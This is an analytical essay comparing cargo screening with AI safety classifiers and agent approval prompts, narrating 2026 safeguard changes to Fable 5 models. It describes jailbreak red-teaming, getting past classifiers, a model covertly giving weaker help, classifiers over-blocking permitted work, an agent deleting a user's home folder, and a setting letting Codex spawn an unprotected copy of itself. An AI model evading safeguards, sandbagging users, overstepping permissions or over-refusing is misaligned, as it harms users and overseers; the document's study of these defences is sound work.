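Customs checks nearly every arriving sea container for radiation. By April 2009, about 98% passed through one of 409 radiation portals at American seaports, and in 2014 a customs official put the share at 99.8%. A portal is a set of tall panels beside a traffic lane. It measures radiation from the cargo and emits none itself, so drivers have no reason to fear it as they feared the imaging machines.

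Trucks pass through the portals as they leave the terminal, typically at about 5 miles an hour. At that speed a 70-foot truck clears the panels in about ten seconds, and it would have had to slow down for the exit anyway.

The portals raise many alarms over harmless cargo, because ceramic tiles, granite, cat litter and some fertilisers are slightly radioactive. Before officials adjusted the settings, perhaps one or two containers in a hundred set off an alarm at a busy port. After an alarm, an officer sends the truck aside and uses a handheld device to identify the radioactive material, which usually shows that it is harmless. If the reading is unclear, the officer can send it to government scientists.

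A small change in the alarm rate can greatly change how long officers spend clearing alarms. Suppose that 5,000 containers leave a port each day and each alarm takes ten minutes to clear. At an alarm rate of 2%, officers spend almost 17 hours a day clearing 100 alarms. At 0.5%, they spend about 4 hours clearing 25. Checking every container for four minutes would take about 333 hours a day.

The government first tried to reduce harmless alarms by developing a portal that could identify materials as the truck drove through. The new portal was much more expensive than the old kind, and GAO doubted that the improvement justified the cost. *Supply Chain Security* (Caldwell 2012) reported that the department ended the programme in July 2011 after spending more than $200 million. Officials later reduced harmless alarms more cheaply by changing the settings on the existing portals. Those portals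 cannot identify a material, but they can compare radiation at different energies. Many natural materials give off relatively more high-energy radiation than weapons-grade uranium does, so a portal can partly discount them. The government does not publish how many dangerous sources the new settings miss, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change made the screening more precise or weakened it.

A smuggler may also be able to shield radioactive material so that a portal does not detect it. Imaging is useful partly because it can reveal the shielding. Portals have lasted more than two decades, but this is not evidence that they would stop a careful smuggler.

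### Cargo on passenger aircraft

The same 2007 law required the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency responsible for airport security, to ensure that half the cargo on passenger aircraft was screened by February 2009 and all of it by August 2010. TSA reported that it had met both deadlines for flights leaving American airports. It did not require full screening on passenger flights arriving from abroad until December 2012.

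Screening can mean an X-ray, a physical search, a swab for traces of explosives or a check by a trained dog, but reviewing the paperwork is not enough. Much of the cargo reaches the airport stacked and wrapped on large pallets, and in 2010 TSA had not approved any machine that could screen a loaded pallet. Airlines would have had to take many pallets apart, screen the boxes and rebuild the pallets shortly before departure.

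TSA therefore began certifying manufacturers, freight forwarders (companies that arrange transport for shippers) and independent screening firms to do the work at their own premises. A certified firm screens each piece before stacking it, then seals and documents the cargo so the airline can tell if anyone has tampered with it. TSA inspects the firms. They bear most of the cost, but their cargo avoids a queue at the airport, and their own staff handle fragile goods. Freight forwarders joined more readily than manufacturers. Without their help, the airlines would probably have missed the 2010 deadline or left a lot of cargo behind.

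TSA accepted a conflict of interest much like the one customs had objected to at foreign terminals, since a freight forwarder also makes money by moving goods quickly. The agency relied heavily on figures the firms reported themselves, and Congress's auditors warned in 2010 that TSA could not verify them. By the official figures, the United States achieved universal screening, but those figures are weak evidence of how carefully each firm checked its cargo.

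In October 2010 terrorists in Yemen hid bombs in printer cartridges and sent them by air to addresses in Chicago. One package travelled part of the way on passenger aircraft. The plot made the screening rule easier to defend because it showed that the threat was real. But the authorities found the bombs after a tip from Saudi intelligence, and officers in England missed one in their first search.

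### X-rays at land crossings

A 2021 law required customs to produce a plan to scan, by 2027, every car, truck and freight train that enters the United States by land. Customs had previously X-rayed a vehicle only if an officer thought it needed a closer look. It now puts large machines ahead of the booth where an officer first questions the driver, so vehicles pass through them on the way there.

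*Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress in January 2026, summarised the agency's findings from September 2025. Customs had estimated that full coverage would take 434 scanning machines. It had ordered 153, but only 52 were fully operational in February 2025, and it did not expect to finish installing the rest until December 2029. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, the share of cars scanned rose from 2% to 8%, and the share of trucks from 16% to 27%.

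Customs estimated in 2020 that installing one truck scanner would cost $1.3 million, but by October 2024 it expected each remaining installation to cost between $4.2 million and $9.7 million. The plan for car scanners left out nine crossings that handle 38% of car traffic on the Mexican border. Three of them are among the busiest, and officials said they did not have enough space. The X-ray machines can also interfere with nearby radiation detectors, which makes it harder to fit both into a small area.

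Finished machines do not always run. Officials at all four regional offices that GAO consulted said they sometimes lacked the staff to operate the machines fully and review the images. In fiscal year 2024, the machines were available 90% of the time on average, against a target of 95%. Drivers can also choose a lane without a scanner, and officers then decide how to inspect them. Customs had a separate target of inspecting all "high-risk" commercial vehicles, but it had not clearly defined "high-risk" and did not report the results.

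The programme is growing, so it would be wrong to call it a failure. But customs will almost certainly miss full coverage in 2027.

### Why some of these checks lasted

| Check | Time per item | Who pays | Who has jurisdiction | After an alarm or suspicious image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea containers scanned abroad | 3–5 minutes, plus the trip to the scanner | Unsettled; mostly the US government in the trials | Foreign governments | US officers ask the host country to open the container, or refuse to let it sail | Never operated as a general rule |
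| Radiation portals at US seaports | About 10 seconds | US government | United States | Officer identifies the source with a handheld device | Nearly all arriving containers |
| Cargo on passenger aircraft | Varies with the method and the size of the piece | Mostly the cargo industry | United States for departures, shared for arrivals | Cargo stays off the aircraft until someone clears it | All cargo, on official figures |
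| X-rays at land crossings | A drive-through scan, plus an officer's review | US government | United States | Dogs, smaller scanners or a manual search | 8% of cars and 27% of trucks in 2024 |

The most useful comparison is between radiation portals, which cover nearly everything, and land-crossing X-rays, which do not. Labour and space explain the difference better than jurisdiction or funding, since Customs runs both systems on American soil with public money. A portal needs an officer's attention only when an alarm sounds, while officers have to review X-ray images even when nothing is wrong. Todd Owen, a senior customs official, said in 2016 that every X-ray system he had seen still needed an operator to find anomalies, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. lawmakers say with new technology, it's time to inspect*. Software may have reduced that work since, and the X-ray programme is newer,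 so the gap in coverage may narrow.

Foreign jurisdiction is also a factor, though a less decisive one, because it makes a universal check harder without ruling it out. TSA applied the same law to air cargo leaving and entering the country, and full screening of arrivals took 28 months longer. The European Union already had a similar system for air cargo, so TSA was not asking it to build something only the United States wanted, and the two sides recognised each other's rules in 2012. Customs kept full scanning of containers at Port Qasim and began it at Aqaba in Jordan in 2016. FreightWaves attributed this to low volumes, a very high threat, dedicated space and local governments that wanted to keep trading with the United States.

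A check is probably also more likely to last if it happens where someone is already handling the goods. Trucks already have to leave a port through a gate, and freight forwarders already have to stack boxes on pallets, but a container moving between ships in Singapore would need an extra journey to be checked. The port trials cannot isolate this effect, because the ports with the most ship-to-ship cargo also tended to be the largest and the least willing to take part.

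The time each item takes matters less than it seems. Screening air cargo piece by piece is slow, but it has lasted because thousands of people share the work and do it before the cargo reaches the airport. Who pays also seems to matter little, since the government pays for portals and industry pays for most air-cargo screening, and both have lasted. A record of catching offenders doesn't explain why controls last either. The portals stayed even though GAO knew of no case in which anyone had used a container to transport a weapon of mass destruction.

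The extension clause explains why the container mandate is still in the law, but probably not why the mandate failed. Without the clause, the ban would have stopped most container trade in July 2012, and Congress would almost certainly have changed the law. The land-crossing law requires only a plan, so customs can miss the 2027 target without having to turn vehicles away.

Four cases from one country cannot show how much each cause contributes, but they suggest that a designer should ask how much human attention a universal check requires for each harmless case. A safety classifier, like a radiation portal, needs no human attention until it raises an alarm, so its burden on honest users depends mostly on how often it flags something harmless and how long users take to get past the alarm.

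## Setting the threshold of an AI safety classifier

Suppose an AI company receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its safety classifier stops 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore stops 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so a user it stops is almost certainly innocent.

The ratio of wrongful stops to catches depends on how rare misuse is as well as on how good the classifier is. If 1,000 of the requests were harmful, the same classifier would stop only about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one it caught. With 100 harmful requests, the company would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.001% to reach one wrongful stop per catch.

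### How the threshold trades one mistake for the other

A classifier typically scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and its operators choose the threshold, which is the score at which it starts to block. If they lower the threshold, the classifier misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. No threshold removes both mistakes, because some harmless requests look more dangerous than some harmful ones. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, so their requests can look dangerous.

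The figures below come from a simple model in which the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow separate bell curves of the same width. The centres of the curves are 4.65 standard deviations apart for the ordinary classifier, which produces the 99% and 1% rates above, and 5.65 apart for the better classifier.

| Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | Harmless requests stopped, ordinary classifier | Harmless requests stopped, better classifier |
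|---:|---:|---:|
| 95 | 13,000 | 300 |
| 99 | 100,000 | 4,400 |
| 99.9 | 590,000 | 52,000 |

Raising the ordinary classifier's catch rate from 95% to 99% catches four more harmful requests a day but wrongly stops about 87,000 more harmless ones. Raising it again to 99.9% catches less than one more harmful request and wrongly stops another 490,000 harmless ones. The better classifier can catch 99.9% of harmful requests while stopping only about half as many harmless ones as the ordinary classifier does at 99%.

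A company can also use the whole improvement to make the control more convenient for users. If it replaced the ordinary classifier, set to catch 99%, with the better one, set to catch 95%, wrongful stops would fall by 99.7%, but misses would rise from one a day to five. Users would be much happier even though the control had eroded. A large fall in wrongful stops is therefore not enough to show that a company has refined its classifier.

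To choose a threshold, the company has to compare the costs of the two mistakes. It should block a request when

chance of harm × harm that blocking prevents > chance of no harm × cost of a wrongful stop

If blocking a harmless request costs the user $2 and blocking a harmful one prevents $2 million of damage, the company should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Nearly every request it blocks near that threshold will be harmless. The company can therefore be right to block a request even when the user is correct that it was harmless.

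Nobody can reliably estimate the harm of helping someone build a biological weapon, but the rule does clarify what people disagree about. Blocking prevents only the harm that the model would add beyond the help available elsewhere. How much a wrongful block hurts an honest user depends on what she gets instead. If a fallback model gives her a decent answer, the block hurts her less, and the company can justify blocking more.

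### A deliberately cautious launch

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a wide safety margin. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on another model's answers). They sent requests in these areas to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, but to most requests about biology and chemistry.

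On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It said it blocked more on the new models because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the new models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The skill is useful in gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

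Anthropic later estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz defended the decision from outside the company. He argued that customers who disliked being sent to Opus 5% of the time would otherwise have had only Opus, though he still wanted the rate to fall to 1% and then to 0.1%. His argument is persuasive for most customers. It is less persuasive for biologists, who gained almost nothing from the new model, though they could still use Opus.

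Anthropic published some evidence on whether its safeguards miss harmful cybersecurity requests. An outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model to get round its safeguards), and the model complied with none of the requests. Outsiders seeking a reward spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get round the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. The launch announcement gave no comparable figures for biology.

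### The restriction that users could not see

Fable 5 also restricted help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. When it detected such a request, it deliberately gave weaker help without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that reports its safety tests. Researchers found the paragraph within hours.

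Goldman (2026) collected their objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to have his access to tools he needed for research underhandedly taken away. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a non-profit research group, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase its power over them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy would strengthen the argument that companies exaggerate AI risks to protect a monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

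Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), its main defence was that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

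Hiding a restriction can make it harder to probe, since an attacker who sees a block knows to try something else. But it also prevents honest users from noticing mistakes. A researcher who receives a poor answer may abandon a good idea or spend days looking for a fault in her own code. She cannot report a false positive she does not know about, so the company loses some of the evidence it needs to check that false positives are rare.

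By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the API would receive a reason. The company warned that users might see more false positives as it adjusted the classifiers. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

The restriction remained after the change, and Anthropic's statement gave no figures for missed requests before or after it, so the available evidence shows neither erosion nor refinement. The complaints succeeded very quickly, even though the restriction affected little traffic. The people affected had large audiences, and they objected to the secrecy at least as much as to the lost help.

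### The export controls and a stricter classifier

Export controls imposed on 12 June led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic said the controls followed a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic disputed how serious this was. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company described the behaviour as routine defensive work that Fable 5 had blocked only as part of its safety margin.

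A classifier has a safety margin when it blocks requests that are probably safe as well as those that are clearly dangerous. The margin is useful partly because someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests that were probably safe anyway. If the classifier blocked only clearly dangerous requests, the same person would reach something dangerous. But the margin works this way only if governments and customers can tell a breach of the margin from a breach that reaches dangerous material.

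There was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, so Anthropic drafted a scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero regardless of the other factors.

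Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the stricter coding classifier. Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests it would flag. Its figure of over 99% blocked covers only the reported technique, so it does not give an overall miss rate. Anthropic said that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both versions extremely strong.

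This change made the classifier stricter, and probably placed a large burden on honest programmers relative to the little harm Anthropic thought the reported technique could do. The pressure came from a government, which could take the whole product off the market, while users could only complain about quality, as many did. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalled that users in July were convinced Fable 5 had become less intelligent. Outside testers took a day to find that the model was the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

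After the return, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers were supposed to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many, block "a large fraction" as safety margin |
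| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, reading logs | Allow, though the margin still catches some |

A security engineer can use this list to tell whether Anthropic blocked her work by mistake or on purpose. A mistake is worth reporting because a better classifier could fix it. If the block was deliberate, she needs a rule change or verified access.

### Fewer biology blocks in August

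Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules before retraining its biology classifier. The retrained classifier followed on 7 August and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) called the change a loosening, while Anthropic described it as better discrimination between harmless and dual-use questions. Both descriptions are partly right. Anthropic's diagram shows the threshold moving so that the classifier allows more, and the company said the classifier had also become better at subtle distinctions. A narrower safety margin would normally let more harm through, but whether this one did depends on how much the classifier improved.

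The evidence suggests that the new classifier was a refinement but does not establish it. The classifier kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design, but Anthropic gave no figure in its announcement to support its claim that harmful requests would "generally" trigger it. To confirm a refinement, an assessor would need to know what share of the same set of harmful requests each version caught, with separate results for people who disguise their purpose. Anthropic could publish those shares without releasing the requests.

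The average burden fell sharply, but professional biologists, who had lost the most from the original rule, saw little change. A patient could now ask Fable 5 about a blood test, and doctors and nurses could use it for more of their work. A virologist still got Opus for most of her research.

### A new rule for finding vulnerabilities

Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 on 1 September with revised cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's announcement promised about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session and also claimed 60% fewer false positives. These claims differ because some earlier interventions were not false positives under the company's definition. Anthropic had deliberately blocked some of the work involved in looking for vulnerabilities in source code, which users could now do.

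Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 contains the best evidence in the series because it reports on both wrongful blocks and missed harmful content. The company measured wrongful blocks by taking real traffic from two older models and using an AI grader to pick out purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Its classifiers scored at the top of the scale on a separate set of harmful examples.

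If two classifiers both catch every example in a test, the test cannot show which would miss more in harder cases. Anthropic therefore also used an automated attacker that could make 400 calls to the model, see when it was blocked, and go back and try again. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

Outside testers obtained similar results. Trajectory Labs got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests. In four sessions its testers obtained one, but only with a second, less capable model supplying critical steps. Gray Swan's automated attacker extracted useful information for none of 100 harmful questions and two of 100 dual-use ones. Zero out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

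For defensive coding, the change was probably a refinement. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks, yet the classifier blocked defensive work less often. That required a better classifier or different rules, and Anthropic had both.

Allowing vulnerability discovery needs a separate justification, since no classifier result can show that an activity is safe to permit. The capability tests provide some support for allowing it. Without safeguards, the new model found a vulnerability in 78.7% of trials on one test, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5, which Anthropic already allowed to do this work. On the same test, the new model took full control of the target program 17 times, compared with 4 for Opus 5. It was therefore about as good as Opus 5 at finding vulnerabilities but much better at exploiting them, and Anthropic set the limit on permitted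 use between those two activities.

However, an easy flaw counts the same as a hard one in the test. In July, Anthropic still aimed to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models could not find. The rule for Fable 5.1 depends instead on whether the user has the source code, on the reasoning that defenders usually have it and attackers often do not. A classifier can apply this rule more easily, but attackers can read open-source code too. If the controls eroded at all in September, it was probably through this change.

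The safeguards also include the model's own refusals, and the system card gives both error rates for these without the classifiers. In tests of Anthropic's consumer app, refusals of harmless but sensitive requests fell from 0.59% for Fable 5 to 0.34% for Fable 5.1, while the share of harmful requests handled safely stayed at about 99.5%. Without the app's instructions, that share fell from 96.9% to 94.7%, while refusals of harmless requests were already close to zero. Much of the decline compared with other recent models came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model declined the request but then added practical detail, and Anthropic graded these answers strictly. Developers who build on the model without those instructions may therefore depend more on the other safeguards.

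### The record up to Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and kept the same division between Fable and Mythos. It described the public model's safeguards as "strong", which doesn't show whether the classifiers improved. It had also recently expanded its verification programmes, which helps some specialists whom the August and September changes left out but doesn't change the threshold for everyone else.

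| Date in 2026 | Change | Missed-harm evidence given with it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Hidden restriction becomes visible | No figures | Better notice, same restriction |
| 1 July | Stricter coding classifier | Over 99% of one technique blocked | Tightening |
| 7 August | Biology fallbacks down about 85% | "Generally" still triggers | Probably refinement, unconfirmed |
| 1 September | Fewer blocks on defensive coding | Harmful test set caught, similar resistance to attack | Refinement, fairly well supported |
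| 1 September | Source-code vulnerability finding allowed | Capability tests against Opus 5 | Rule change, partly supported |

Complaints alone do not seem to explain these changes, because professional biologists bore most of the burden but were not among the first to benefit. Anthropic relaxed the classifiers first where it could most easily separate harmless work from dangerous work. It had also promised at launch, before most customers had tried the model, to reduce false positives.

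Commercial pressure probably affected the speed of the change. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Axios interpreted the September release as an effort to retain customers. A company trying to retain customers has a reason to announce the fall in wrongful stops prominently and say less about misses, whether or not the change is a refinement.

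### What softens a wrongful stop

Falling back to another model makes the largest difference to honest users, because they still get an answer when a safeguard intervenes. In Anthropic's results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where its safeguards intervened. On most of the other tests, an Opus model took over and could still earn credit.

Safeguards can still make a model's answers worse. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. paddo attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards interrupting tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Opus 5 scored 52.3%, so on this test the safeguards seem to have removed more than half of the new model's advantage over Opus 5. Some of the gap may be chance, and these tasks are harder than most people's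 work. The customers most likely to notice the difference are those who pay for the best model to do hard tasks.

A fallback also gives a weaker model to anyone the classifier correctly stops. That is acceptable only if the weaker model has adequate safeguards or cannot do the dangerous task. paddo noted that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Designers should therefore test the two models together, since an attacker can use both.

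A user who is notified when a safeguard is applied knows that a poor answer may not be the best available, so she can check it or go elsewhere. An attacker who is notified knows when to try again. Fable 5.1's results against the automated attacker, which could see each block, suggest that a company can notify users without making its safeguards easy to defeat. Hiding the restriction in June had let the company avoid the work of making its safeguards that robust.

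When a classifier blocks a request, the reason given to the user should at least identify the category. A programmer who knows that a cybersecurity classifier blocked her request can separate the sensitive part of a job from the rest. A more specific reason would help her more, but it would also help someone trying to learn exactly what the classifier lets through. Naming only the category is probably the right compromise for unverified users, and a company could give verified users more detail.

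Ways to correct a wrong block are the weakest of these measures. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for an earlier model, suggested that users rephrase, switch to another model or send feedback. It warned that ordinary technical text could trigger the filters, such as the long codes that programming tools use to label versions of code. The first two options made the user change how she worked to suit the filter, and feedback might improve a later version but would not get her current question answered.

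Correcting a fault for everyone took much longer than switching models. Anthropic changed the hidden restriction within about two days, but the broad biology block lasted 59 days, and the coding classifier introduced on 1 July ran for two months before it was revised in September. A company could publish a target for how quickly it corrects such faults, as software suppliers often do for security fixes. It could also ask a reviewer to examine a sample of disputed blocks each week and report how many were mistakes.

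### How far the costs can fall

Fable 5's classifiers developed from a method that Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, uses an AI model to generate many examples of each, and trains a classifier on them. Two papers report how much this increases refusals and computing. They mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower area than Fable 5's classifiers do.

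*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks both the user's input and the model's output. In automated tests, the system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean about 38,000 extra refusals a day in the example of 10 million daily requests. It also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

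The paper's best-known safety result comes from an early prototype, which testers attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. That prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic later invited the public to attack a version with a low refusal rate, four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. No tested system combined the prototype's robustness with the later version's 0.38%.

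*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduced both refusals and computing. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, or about 5,000 requests in 10 million. It added about 1% to the computing the model needed alone, one-fortieth as much as a single large classifier that read every exchange in full. Over 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak.

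The saving in compute came from checking exchanges in two stages. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, screens every exchange using almost no extra compute. It passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. If the larger classifier adds 25% to the compute for each exchange it examines, but examines only 5% of exchanges, it adds 1.25% on average. The probe can have a low threshold because its false positives only lead to a second check that the user never notices. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards use the same design.

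These results show that an AI company can protect a narrow area with very little friction. They do not show that Fable 5 should have achieved 0.05% at launch. Few honest people ask questions that closely resemble building a nerve agent, but thousands of programmers do work every day that resembles the early stages of a cyberattack. The rates also measure different things, since the papers report the share of requests and Anthropic's 5% is a share of sessions. A classifier that wrongly stopped 0.05% of requests, each independently, would interrupt about 2.5% of 50-request sessions.

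A company can reduce friction further by letting some checks flag a conversation without stopping it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges each conversation just after it answers. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. On Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. The method also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This is direct evidence of false negatives that none of the announcements about fewer interventions had included.

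A 1% false-positive rate is much easier to tolerate here than in a classifier that blocks. If the 10 million requests were separate conversations, the method would still flag about 100,000 harmless ones a day. Users would notice nothing, but no team could read all those conversations, so Claude also gives each conversation a priority score for human review.

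## Replacing approval prompts that users click through

Approval prompts interrupt honest users far more often than safety classifiers do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began having a second AI model decide most of these approvals.

### How a coding agent asks permission

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The agent can read and search her files without asking, because neither changes anything. Until August 2026, by default it stopped before running a command or editing a file and showed her what it proposed. She could approve the action, reject it or click "don't ask again". She could also write an allow rule, a standing permission for every command that begins with certain words.

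OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands but has no network access. It asks for approval only when it needs to go beyond these limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) points out that many of these requests are mundane, and gives the example of an agent that stops every few minutes for permission to contact google.com.

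If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 15 seconds to read properly, the programmer spends about four hours reading for each dangerous one she finds. Approving all 1,000 after a second each takes 17 minutes. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic puts the actual load at dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. People faced with this many prompts tend to stop paying attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. The American cargo inspectors who opened only the nearest boxes had probably responded to volume in a similar way.

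### How users escape the prompts

The easiest way for users to get past a prompt is to approve it without reading it. Anthropic had put the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts at 93%, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. But users rejected 39% of whole plans. Some of them may have simply wanted the work done differently, but the rate still shows that people object when a proposal is in terms they can judge.

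Other users write standing permissions that are far too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A rule for Python permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. OpenAI found the same rule among a sizeable minority of its internal Codex users. It also found one configuration file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its protections off.

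The remaining way to avoid the prompts is to switch the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin that way, and 62% of users have either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of these sessions may run on disposable machines where little can go wrong, but others do not. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access with neither a sandbox nor an automatic reviewer. He explained that the model tried to change the home folder setting to point to a temporary folder, and deleted the user's home folder by mistake.

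These workarounds leave the official rule unchanged, so an assessor who read only the product's documentation would conclude that a person authorises every risky command, even though in many sessions nobody does.

### What 1,053 testers missed

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did not run it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier.

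| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Of the 116 that the classifier missed, the testers stopped only 6. Having a person review every command as well, with either able to block it, would therefore have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

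The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of that drop could be because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, but fatigue probably explains most of it.

The study tested only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often the classifier would block honest users' safe ones. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The best available figure for wrongful blocks is the 0.4% that Anthropic measured on its employees' actions, and even that adds up over a long session. Gusto, a payroll company, found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at 0.4% per action, false positives alone would produce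 a block in 10% of sessions with only 26 checked actions each, so we can't tell from Gusto's figure how many of the blocks were correct.

### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic's replacement, called auto mode, became the default for new sessions on its main paid plans on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version extended it to every plan. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision.

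When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. The user is involved only if the agent asks her directly or if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, at which point Claude Code returns to manual approval. After a false positive, the agent therefore usually retries without needing the user's attention. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow rules while it is running, because a user's old rule for Python would otherwise let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

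OpenAI released its equivalent, Auto-review, in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under the old system. Instead, a separate AI agent reviewed them, approving 713 and refusing 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

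So she sees 3 prompts instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction (OpenAI's general figure is roughly 200-fold). The sandbox contributes as much as the reviewer, because it handles 93% of the actions without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, therefore advises users who see too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first. It recommends narrow permissions, such as one for a particular testing command, and warns that a rule allowing all Python commands often removes the boundary that the reviewer protects.

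OpenAI measured detection mainly on synthetic cases, because its staff's real traffic contains few dangerous ones.

| Test | Share the reviewer caught |
|---|---:|
| Agent oversteps what the user wanted | 90.3% |
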